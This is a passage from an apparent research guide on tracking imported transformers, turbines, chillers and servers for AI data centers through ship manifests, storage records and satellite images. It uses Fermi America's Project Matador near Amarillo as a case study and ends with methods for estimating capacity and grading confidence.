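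Requests to keep a company's name out of vessel manifest data used to take 60 to 90 days by mail, fax or email, according to FreightWaves' *CBP will introduce vessel manifest data confidentiality tool*. FreightWaves' *CBP makes it easier for shippers to obtain manifest data confidentiality* reports that an online tool now approves them within 24 hours. A developer could set up a new company for a project and have its name withheld while the first transformer is still at sea.

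Companies' requests to keep their names out of import records often leave gaps. Each request covers only the exact names on it, so shipments under a subsidiary's name or an unusual spelling can still appear. Requests also expire after two years. Flaaen and colleagues found that Walmart's recorded shipments were close to zero for most of 2007 to 2021 but jumped in 2007, in 2012 and several times after 2017, probably because requests had lapsed. Searching earlier and later years may therefore reveal shipments by a company that seems to have no imports.

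The share of records without an identifiable consignee is an unreliable measure of how many companies hide their names. It fell from 31 percent in 2012 to 8.5 percent in 2013, and was 17 percent in 2021. Importers are unlikely to have become that much more open in one year, so part of the drop may reflect a change in how Panjiva processed the data.

Accredited journalists have an advantage because the regulation lets them copy a withheld name from the manifest, but not publish it while the request is in force. They could use the name to find the right county office or court file and publish what those records show. Other researchers can look for the same shipment in the exporting country's records, which may name the buyer.

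### A receiver listed as "N/A"

It can be hard to tell whether an importer's name was withheld or is simply missing. An ImportGenius page on GE Power Conversion India, which makes electrical equipment, lists the importer as "N/A" on eight of the ten latest shipments, all from November 2025, without defining the term. Over the whole period the page covers, "N/A" accounts for 3,019 of the supplier's 5,133 containers and about two-thirds of the weight.

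Customs more likely withheld the consignee's name than received bills without one. It requires a consignee on every bill, so thousands of containers with an empty field would be surprising. The bill numbers of all eight "N/A" shipments begin with the code EXDO, as does the number of one that names a GE company in the United States, so whoever filed them evidently knew how to fill in the field. The supplier's name is visible throughout, which fits an importer that asked customs to withhold only its own name.

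This evidence isn't conclusive, because ImportGenius may use "N/A" for names that its software failed to read, or for bills made out "to order" without a named buyer. If another seller's copy of the records names the importer, ImportGenius lost the name. If that copy is also blank, customs probably removed the name, though the filer could have left it out. An accredited journalist could check the manifest itself.

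Other parts of the records contain clues. Two descriptions include "INVENERGY CHALK BLUFF". Invenergy is an American energy developer, and Chalk Bluff appears to be a project name. A confidentiality request removes names from the name and address fields and from the marks, but a project name that a clerk types into the description can survive. The next step would be to look for permits under the name Chalk Bluff.

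#### Vague descriptions

The largest of the ten shipments is probably equipment for a solar or battery project, though a researcher could mistake it for a gas-fired plant. Its description is "POWER STATION HTS:", with no tariff number after the colon, and it weighs 444 tonnes. That weight is split among 24 pieces averaging 18.5 tonnes, each in its own twenty-foot container. The descriptions of other shipments on the list include the words "inverter power station", and inverters turn direct current from solar panels or batteries into alternating current for the grid.

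Weight per package can help identify a product when the shipment's description is vague. Two shipments described as "POWER STATION WITHOUT DM SANIL" also average 18.5 tonnes per package, so they probably contain the same product. The two described as inverter stations average 8 tonnes, which suggests a smaller model or a partial unit.

The country field is also misleading. Five of the shipments are recorded as originating in Sri Lanka, although the supplier is Indian. The containers probably changed ships at Colombo, a major transfer port. A search limited to goods from India would have missed all five, and a search for "transformer" would have missed most of the list.

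Vague descriptions make switchgear, cooling parts and prefabricated electrical rooms harder to identify than large transformers, because a single 200-tonne piece stands out whatever the filer calls it. For the smaller equipment, the supplier's product catalog is often the best way to find out what a shipment contained.

### Consolidated shipments

Equipment that doesn't fill a container often shares one with other companies' goods. The public record may then name only the freight forwarder that arranged the shipment. The process usually has five steps:

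1. Several sellers send their goods to a forwarder's warehouse near the port of departure. The forwarder issues a house bill for each, naming the seller, the buyer and the goods.
2. The forwarder packs everything into one container and books it on a ship. The ocean carrier issues a master bill for the whole container, usually with the forwarder's local office as shipper and its American office as consignee.
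3. At least 24 hours before the container is loaded, the carrier sends the details of the master bill to US customs. The forwarder files the house bills itself or has the carrier do it.
4. Customs removes any withheld names and adds the records to its daily public file.
5. In the United States, the forwarder unpacks the container and sends each buyer's goods on by truck. The delivery papers for this last stage are private.

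The house bill is therefore the one to look for. But it too can name another forwarder instead of the real buyer, because forwarders sometimes share containers or receive goods on a buyer's behalf.

In data from Flaaen and colleagues, two logistics companies, Expeditors International and UPS Supply Chain Solutions, were the consignees for almost 9 percent of US container imports by volume in 2020. That share includes both shared containers and full containers for a single customer. It also covers every kind of goods, so it doesn't show how often logistics companies are the consignees for data-center equipment.

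Consolidation mainly affects cabinets, pumps, control equipment and spare parts. A large transformer takes up its own space on the ship and normally has its own bill. The clearest sign of a shared container is the same container number on several house bills with different buyers. Crate marks can sometimes identify the final customer. If they don't, the record is evidence that the equipment entered the country, but its destination can't be determined from the forwarder's address.

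### Bonded warehouses and foreign-trade zones

An importer can delay paying duty on equipment by keeping it in a bonded warehouse or a foreign-trade zone. Customs lets companies store imported goods in a bonded warehouse for up to five years before they pay. A foreign-trade zone is a site inside the United States that counts as outside the country for most customs duties. Goods can stay there indefinitely, and with permission a company can use them to make other products, such as servers from imported boards.

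In both cases, the shipping record may give the address of the warehouse or zone. A distributor could receive 40 cooling units at one address near Houston and send them to five data centers over the next two years. An observer who mistook the recorded address and arrival date for those of the final delivery could place the equipment in the wrong city and date its delivery up to two years too early.

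Servers suit trade zones because their makers import expensive parts and assemble them in the United States. Cooling units and smaller transformers may also sit in warehouses when a data center is behind schedule. The heaviest transformers are less likely to, because every extra stop requires another crane and perhaps another road permit.

The delivery address in a shipping record may be a warehouse, not the data center where the equipment will be installed. Signs of this include many unrelated suppliers shipping to the same address and satellite images that show a warehouse there. Companies that want to manufacture in a trade zone must notify the federal board that oversees the zones, which publishes the notices in the Federal Register. Each notice lists the company, the location, the finished product and the imported parts. A notice can explain why a server maker's imports all go to one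 industrial park, but it doesn't identify who bought the finished racks.

Official statistics give a rough measure of the change in goods in storage. The Census Bureau publishes one series for all goods that arrive and another for goods that enter the American market, including those leaving warehouses and zones. If $500 million of transformers arrived in a year and $300 million entered the market, stocks in warehouses and zones rose by roughly $200 million.

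### How much could appear in ship records

The Census Bureau also publishes the value of imports by sea and by air for each tariff code. The basic calculation is:

Sea share = value of imports by sea ÷ value of all imports

Ship records of imports leave out domestically made machines, so the chance that a delivery could appear in them is the share of supply that is imported multiplied by the share of those imports that arrives by sea. Tariff codes are too broad to isolate data-center equipment, but published estimates and country shares give a rough idea of the limits on that chance.

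#### Large transformers

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports would make up about 80 percent of US power-transformer supply in 2025, with American factories supplying the rest. Large transformers from Europe or Asia have to come by sea, while those from Mexico and Canada usually come by road or rail.

If Mexico and Canada supply a quarter of the imports, ship records could contain 60 percent of all large transformers that American buyers receive. If 83 percent of those records have an identifiable consignee, as in 2021, the records with identifiable consignees would cover 50 percent of the transformers. If half of the named consignees are forwarders or the makers' own sales companies, a search for the customer's name would find only one transformer in four.

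The estimate is sensitive to the assumed share from Mexico and Canada. US Trade Numbers' *Imports* series ranks Mexico as the largest source of power supplies and transformers in February 2024. This is poor evidence about large transformers, because the class was 18th among US imports by value but only 92nd by weight, which suggests that light, expensive electronics dominate it.

#### Gas turbines

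A national average is less useful for turbines because a few large orders can change it, and whether an order appears in import records depends on the choice of maker. The 41 permanent turbines for xAI's Southaven plant, about 1,240 MW in all, are American-made and should leave no import records, while the company's five Doosan turbines, totaling 1,900 MW, will have to be imported.

If xAI receives both orders in full, ship records could cover about 60 percent of the capacity but only five of the 46 machines. Those five are the Doosan turbines, and a researcher with complete ship data still could not find any of the turbines at Southaven.

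#### Servers

Each country's share of server imports helps set an upper limit on the share of servers that arrive by sea. That limit is about 69 percent, assuming that servers from Mexico traveled by sea as often as Mexican goods in general did in 2019 and that all other servers came by ship. The true figure must be much lower, because many servers from Taiwan come by air.

Figures for computer parts, which include server boards, suggest how much lower the limit for servers could be. US Trade Numbers reports $21 billion in imports through the Los Angeles, Chicago O'Hare, Anchorage and Dallas Fort Worth airports. Its figures for Taiwan and Vietnam each imply total imports of about $51 billion, so the four airports handled 41 percent. If the same share of non-Mexican servers came by air, that limit would fall to about 42 percent. Counting imports through other airports would lower it further.

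How much of the supply is domestic depends on how "domestic" is defined. A rack assembled in Houston may get most of its value from chips made in Taiwan. For tracing deliveries, the place of final assembly matters more than where the chips were made.

### What an empty search means

A search that finds nothing is evidence against a delivery only to the extent that the search would have found one. Assuming that it never produces a false match, the calculation is:

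Odds after an empty search = odds before × (1 − visible share)

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a transformer has reached a site, and that public records would show one in five such deliveries. If a search finds no record, the odds of delivery fall from 1:1 to 0.8:1, which lowers the probability only to 44 percent. If the records would show nine in ten deliveries, the same result would lower it to 9 percent.

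Deliveries to one site are rarely independent, so several missing records may be weaker evidence than they seem. If a campus needed ten transformers and each had an independent one-in-five chance of appearing in the records, the probability of finding none would be about 11 percent. But if the same contractor ordered all ten from the same American factory, or withheld its name on every bill of lading, ten missing records are hardly better evidence than one.

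A second source helps most when it covers shipments the first one misses. Buying ship data from another company adds little, because both companies start from the same government file. Requesting copies of road permits is much more useful, since they can reveal American-made transformers and imported ones whose importers withheld their names.

A researcher can also measure the share of deliveries that a search of ship records can find. The researcher starts with deliveries already confirmed by other evidence, such as 20 transformers that appear in road permits or photographs, and searches the ship records for each one, using only the information that would be available for an unknown site. If the search finds four, the estimated share is one in five, though with only 20 cases the true share could easily be one in ten or two in five. Transformers and servers need separate tests because they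 reach the country by different routes.

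## From delivery to working capacity

An observer who finds a transformer or turbine knows roughly where it is, but not when it will start operating. Several steps remain between the port and a running data center, and a project can stall at any of them. The wait has ranged from three months or less to well over a year, depending mostly on the type of machine and what else was ready when it arrived.

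### The steps after arrival

Most power equipment goes through the first five steps below, and the servers come last. Each step leaves some sign that an outsider can look for.

1. Transport. A hauler may need months to plan a superload, while an ordinary truck can leave the port the next day. A photograph at the site's gate is the best evidence that the trip is over.
2. Foundations. A large turbine or transformer stands on a thick slab of reinforced concrete, which engineers usually design for that model. Concrete normally takes about four weeks to reach its design strength, so a machine that arrives at a bare site will wait longer than that. Satellite images show the slabs clearly until the equipment covers them.
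3. Assembly and connection. Crews refit the parts that traveled separately. With a large transformer they then dry the inside under vacuum and fill the tank with oil, which typically takes a few weeks. A turbine needs fuel lines, an exhaust stack, controls and a step-up transformer.
4. Fuel or grid supply. A gas plant needs a pipeline and normally an air permit, and a grid-powered site needs the utility to finish its line and substation. Pipeline and utility filings often give planned dates.
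5. Testing. Engineers run each machine alone and then the whole system together. In a new data hall they often use load banks, which are large electric heaters that stand in for servers. A thermal image of a hot exhaust stack may therefore show a test and not a data center at work.
6. Servers. Technicians connect the racks to power, coolant and the network, and test them again. In a finished hall this can take only weeks.

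Many of these steps overlap, so adding up their durations gives too late a date. The part of the site that finishes last sets the schedule:

Earliest operating date = latest of the dates when power, cooling, building and racks are ready + final testing

If the turbines can run in March, the racks arrive in May and the chillers are ready in June, the hall can't open before June. The opening date is therefore hard to estimate from a turbine delivered to an empty field, and much easier to estimate from a chiller delivered to a campus that already has power and a finished building, because little else remains to be done there.

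### How long the steps have taken

Published times start and end at different events, so an observer should write down both. The table compares four sites.

| Site | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Southaven | First trailer-mounted turbines reach the plant | At least nine turbines running | 3 months or less |
| A multi-building site in Epoch AI's database | All backup generators for one building delivered | Building operating, by Epoch AI's estimate | About 8 months |
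| Stargate Abilene | Vertical construction begins | First buildings go live | 13 months |
| Homer City | First large turbine reported on its foundation | Planned first power | 15 to 17 months |

The Southaven turbines went from delivery to operation quickly because they stayed on their trailers, at a former power plant site. Homer City's much larger turbines also need steam equipment and a fuel supply.

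The 13-month figure for Abilene comes from Cleanview's *Fermi America (Project Matador)*, a profile of another Texas campus, and it covers whole buildings instead of one type of equipment. Crews at Abilene worked around the clock, so the figure is closer to a minimum than to an average for a campus of that size.

An observer can estimate when delivered equipment will start working from the most similar known case. For a trailer-mounted turbine delivered to a site with a gas supply and a finished hall, one to three months is a reasonable estimate. For a large turbine in a combined-cycle plant, the estimate is more than a year from the day crews set it on its foundation. An observer can't estimate a date for a turbine that has only reached a port and whose developer has no construction contract and no tenant. Fermi America's turbines were in that position for months.

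### Turbines for an empty site

Fermi America, now usually called Fermi, is a Texas company co-founded by former US energy secretary Rick Perry. It is developing Project Matador, a data-center campus near Amarillo that it hopes will eventually have up to 17 GW of gas, nuclear and other power. In December 2025 the company, which had never built a data center, expected to deliver the first gigawatt by the end of 2026, according to Bisnow's *Rick Perry's Fermi Loses $150M In Construction Funding From Prospective Tenant*.

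Its equipment purchases made that date look possible. Cleanview lists about 2 GW of gas generation that the company had bought, leased or provisionally reserved.

| Equipment | How Fermi obtained it | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Seven GE TM2500 gas turbines | Lease | 157.5 MW |
| Three GE Frame 6B gas turbines and a steam turbine | Bought used | 135 MW in simple cycle, over 200 MW in combined cycle |
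| Six Siemens SGT-800 gas turbines and a steam turbine | Bought unused from Firebird LNG | 478 MW in combined cycle, over 400 MW at the site's altitude |
| Three Siemens SGT6-5000F gas turbines | Letter of intent | Up to 1,100 MW in combined cycle |

Between a quarter and a third of the total depends on steam. That part would not be available until Fermi had also installed the boilers and steam turbines, which usually start later than the gas turbines.

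On February 9, 2026, Fermi America (2026) announced that the six SGT-800s and their generators had arrived at the Port of Houston on seven ships from four countries. Moving them to Amarillo would take more than 400 truckloads, and the equipment needed over 36 oversized or heavy lifts. That is about 67 truckloads and six heavy lifts per turbine, so counting ships or trucks would not show how many turbines were delivered. The trucks would be container chassis, and many of the loads probably look like ordinary freight. A researcher relying on superload permits would see only a small part of the delivery.

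The company expected the six turbines to provide about a third of its first gigawatt, which is plausible for the gas turbines without steam. Eric Funderburk, who covered the arrival for the industry service IIR News Intelligence, reports a rating of 50 to 62 MW each, or up to 372 MW for six. Amarillo is about 3,600 feet above sea level, which reduces output by roughly 11 percent, to about 330 MW.

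The site was not ready for them. According to Funderburk, Fermi had paused construction the week before because it was still waiting for a state air permit. Toby Neugebauer, then the chief executive, said the company had finished its first phase so fast that it didn't want to risk "getting a speeding ticket" from the regulator. The permit came on February 25, but April satellite images that Cleanview examined showed cleared land, no data-center buildings and hardly any change since February. By contrast, the shell of the first building at Abilene was already complete six months after groundbreaking there.

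On June 30, Fermi (2026) announced that it had chosen the construction company Primoris to build the "balance of plant" for the six turbines, which is everything else they need to work as a power station. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026), which advised Fermi, lists foundations, underground utilities and the connections between the units as part of this work. So the permanent foundations were still among the work to be done twenty weeks after Fermi announced that the turbines had arrived. The two companies were then still negotiating the full construction agreement. Primoris's work covers only the simple-cycle phase, so the steam equipment will need more work later.

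In July, Fermi (2026) published another announcement, headlined "Fermi Announces First Siemens Turbines Arrive at Port of Houston". These were SGT6-5000Fs, the much larger model of which the company had planned to buy three. They can't have been the first Siemens turbines to land, since six had been announced at the same port in February. The company may have meant the first of the larger model, or the first it had ordered directly from Siemens Energy, since the SGT-800s came through Firebird LNG. A researcher who saw only the July headline could conclude that the February delivery never happened, while one who remembered February could take the July announcement for a late report of the same delivery and leave out the largest machines on the list.

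Baxtel's *Fermi America*, an entry in a data-center directory, dates the first turbines' arrival at the site itself to the fall of 2026, about seven months or more after the February announcement. The entry doesn't give the turbines' model, so the SGT-800s may have arrived even later.

### Why the turbines had to wait

A shortage of customers explains the delay better than any problem with the machines. In September 2025 Fermi signed a non-binding letter of intent with a tenant it described only as investment-grade. In November the tenant agreed to advance up to $150 million for construction, according to Converge Digest's *Fermi Faces Market Turbulence as First Project Matador Tenant Steps Back* (2025), which draws on Fermi's Securities and Exchange Commission filing. The tenant ended that agreement on December 11 without paying anything. Reuters' *Data center REIT Fermi tumbles 40% after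 potential customer backs out* (2025) reported that the two sides were still discussing a lease.

The turbines still reached Houston two months later. Fermi had bought them before the tenant left, and manufacturing and shipping don't stop when a lease falls through. Because lead times are now so long, equipment will often arrive after the reason for ordering it has gone. Such a delivery shows what the developer intended a year or two earlier.

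On March 30, 2026, Fermi's chief financial officer told investors that the company would not put significant money into construction until it had a tenant. Cleanview also quotes him as warning that Fermi might have to "surrender collateral to preserve liquidity", meaning the Siemens turbines. He and Neugebauer left their posts in April. Bloomberg Government's *Fermi Plans to Hire New CEO and Secure Tenant Within 90 Days* (2026) reports that in mid-May the company still described the work as "progressing on schedule" and promised a binding tenant agreement within 90 days. An observer relying only on that statement and the February delivery would have badly misjudged the state of the site.

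In August, Fermi signed a lease with TensorWave, which rents out AI computing on AMD's chips. On October 13, Fermi announced that AMD would provide credit support for a first phase of 222 MW, which would have made it easier to borrow against the project. On November 12, Fermi announced agreements with a hyperscaler for 600 MW and ended the TensorWave lease. According to Baxtel, the new customer will prepay $200 million and put $15 million toward early construction. The campus description higher up the same Baxtel page still lists the TensorWave lease as signed but not yet in effect, so a single web page can mix information from different dates.

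The announcement doesn't name the hyperscaler, so Amazon's return should count as unconfirmed until Amazon, a lender or a regulatory filing identifies it as the customer. Amazon is an obvious guess because Neugebauer told Business Insider in 2025 that it was the tenant that later withdrew. But Fermi denied that report at the time, and an old, disputed remark about the earlier tenant is poor evidence of who the new customer is.

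There is also no firm basis for a date of first power. Baxtel lists the site for 2028 but doesn't specify whether that means the first electricity or the first data center. A rough check gives a similar date. If crews had started the first building on the day of the November announcement and matched Abilene's 13 months, it would open in December 2027, a year after the first gigawatt was originally due.

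A separate plant on the campus has a clearer timetable but no fixed start date. In August, Fermi agreed that Hillcore Energy would finance, build and own about 2.6 GW of generation there. AJ Bell's *Fermi inks 2.6 gigawatt strategic alliance with Hillcore Energy* reports that the first block, about 350 MW, should produce power within 24 months of the notice to proceed, the formal instruction to start work. That notice depends on final agreements, so the 24 months may not have begun.

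The equipment in Houston stayed the same through all these changes. Its capacity did not help predict whether the campus would have a customer for 222 MW, a customer for 600 MW or no customer.

### One machine in several places

The Matador turbines also show how easily an observer can count the same equipment more than once. The six SGT-800s appeared in a purchase announcement in 2025, an arrival notice in February 2026 and a construction agreement in June. Someone who logged each report as a new project would count 18 turbines. The larger machines went through the same stages. OK Energy Today's *Fermi America announces next major step in development of Amarillo data center* (2025) covered the letter of intent for 1.1 GW of F-class equipment, which included the turbines that landed in July.

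Different capacity figures make the repetition harder to notice. Writers can report the same six SGT-800s as 478 MW, a little over 400 MW or a third of a gigawatt, depending on whether they include steam and allow for altitude. Readers can also mistake two plants for one. Hillcore's first block of 350 MW is almost the same size as the six turbines without steam, but it is a different plant with a different owner.

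The log used for convoys, with one line per load, also works here if it has columns for the dates each machine was ordered, reached port, reached the site, was installed on its foundation and first ran. New information about a machine then goes in its existing line. A serial number is the safest way to identify a machine, but if there isn't one, the model, quantity and seller together are usually enough.

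#### Storage

Equipment can sit for months in a port yard, a warehouse or a laydown yard before it reaches the site. A satellite image of crates in a yard is evidence only of delivery to that yard, and the owner may have several sites in mind. Storage also makes the time between customs clearance and operation a poor measure of how fast a company builds. At Matador, that time includes at least seven months in which the first turbines had not reached the campus.

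Ownership can add to the confusion. Fermi set up a separate company, Fermi Turbine Warehouse II, to finance turbines. "Warehouse" is probably used here in the lending sense of a temporary loan against assets that the borrower will refinance later. A researcher who found the name on a bill of lading or a lien could easily mistake the company for the operator of a storage building. The name is worth adding to a search because shipments under it would not appear in a search for "Fermi America".

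#### Resale and relocation

Fermi America bought its six SGT-800 turbines from Firebird LNG and described them in its 2025 purchase announcement as new and still "in crate". The seller's name suggests that they were once meant for a liquefied-gas project. If so, an analyst who had matched the original order to that project would have had to reassign them to another industry. Fermi's three Frame 6B turbines had already run at an industrial plant in New Jersey, according to Funderburk. Because they were already in the country, their move to Texas would not create an import record and should not raise a national count of gas turbines.

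Turbines can also be removed from a site after delivery. The finance chief's remark about collateral meant that a lender might take the SGT-800s and sell them. Because buyers wait years for new machines, the turbines would probably go to another site quickly. Neugebauer promised the same investors that he would not let any of the generating sets go, but he was out of the company within three weeks. When a developer is in financial trouble, a recent photograph of the turbines is better evidence that they are still on site than the record of their arrival.

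#### A power plant is not a data center

Dividing the six turbines' 330 MW by 1.3 in February would have given 254 MW of IT power at Amarillo, but this estimate would have been useless because the site had no building to put servers in. Grid power was an equally poor sign of computing. According to Cleanview's timeline, the local utility began supplying the campus with 86 MW in January 2026, three months before the satellite images that showed no buildings.

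A power plant can also sell its output to the grid, as the Homer City plant will, or supply a different customer from the one the developer first announced. Before estimating computing capacity from a plant's generating capacity, an observer should find at least one data hall under construction and some evidence that it will use the plant's electricity.

### Putting the evidence together

A hypothetical campus has its own gas plant and no grid connection. An observer has evidence that nine 35 MW turbines and ninety chillers, which each remove 2 MW of heat, are in working order. Purchase records and photographs account for 900 GB300 racks at 132 kW each.

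| Equipment | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines | 9 × 35 MW × 0.9 for heat and altitude | About 284 MW of facility power |
| Turbines, converted | 284 MW ÷ 1.3 | About 218 MW of IT power |
| Chillers | 90 × 2 MW | 180 MW of heat removed |
| Racks | 900 × 132 kW | About 119 MW |

The three figures for computing, 218, 180 and 119 MW, measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. The site needs power, cooling and racks at the same time, so the smallest figure, 119 MW, is the most it can run, provided that the observer has counted all the equipment of each kind.

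The chillers can currently cool at most 180 MW of servers. The turbines could support another 38 MW of computing, but only after the company installed about 19 more chillers. The real limit is somewhat below 180 MW, because the chillers also cool power supplies and other equipment in the building. It could be higher only if the site has cooling that the observer missed, such as dry coolers on a roof.

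This limit doesn't depend much on the assumptions about the turbines. If heat and altitude reduce their output by 15 percent and the facility-to-IT power ratio is 1.4, they would support 191 MW of IT power. With 5 percent and 1.2, they would support 249 MW. Both figures are above the 180 MW that the chillers can support, so cooling remains the limit. The number of working turbines matters more. If two of the nine were spares, the other seven would support about 170 MW, and power would replace cooling as the limit.

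The 119 MW is a minimum for the racks on site, because others may have arrived unnoticed. Network switches and storage would add about 14 percent to the load if Epoch AI's allowance applies, bringing the total for the known racks to 135 MW. But the minimum holds only if the observer has counted each rack once and has evidence that it reached this campus. A purchase order for 900 racks isn't sufficient evidence if the buyer has three campuses.

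The power in use could also be lower than this figure. If all the racks are still in crates, the servers are drawing nothing. If technicians have connected every known rack, the computing load can reach between 119 and 180 MW, with 135 MW as a reasonable estimate if there are no other racks.

None of these figures gives a date. A satellite image from June 1 that shows all 90 chillers proves only that they were there by June 1. To date the start of operation, the observer also needs the last observation of the site clearly not running and the first of it running. If a thermal image from June 1 shows nine cold exhaust stacks, and the operator announces on August 15 that customers are using the first hall, the hall opened between those dates. Several thermal images from July showing most of the turbines hot would narrow the range, although the heat could come from load-bank tests.

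### How confident to be

The simplest way to grade a claim about a delivery is to count the independent sources that support it. Each source multiplies the odds that the claim is true, just as an empty search reduces them. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and each source is four times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. One source then raises the odds to 4:1, two to 16:1 and three to 64:1.

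| Independent sources | Probability in this illustration | Confidence | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | None | "The turbines may be at the site" |
| One | 80% | Low | "The developer reports that the turbines are at the site" |
| Two | 94% | Moderate | "The turbines are probably at the site" |
| Three or more | 98% or higher | High | "The turbines are at the site" |

The factor of four is an assumption. It should be lower for a company trying to raise money and higher for a weighed and inspected road load. The wording is deliberately more cautious than the percentages because sources that look independent often aren't.

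Fermi's press release, Funderburk's article and a news item on Baxtel all describe the February delivery of turbines to Houston, for example, but the last two appear to rely on the first, so the three count as one source. A bill of lading from one of the seven ships would be a second source, and a photograph of the turbines on the dock a third. Together, these would still support only the claim that the turbines reached Houston. Claims that the turbines have reached Amarillo, stand on foundations or produce power each need their own sources.

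Fermi's disclosure that its first tenant had ended the funding agreement came only from the company itself, but it deserves more trust than the table suggests, because the news was bad for Fermi and the company had to report it to its regulator. The 600 MW agreement also comes from Fermi, which badly needed good news, so it should stay at low confidence until the customer confirms it or satellite images show that a first building has gone up.
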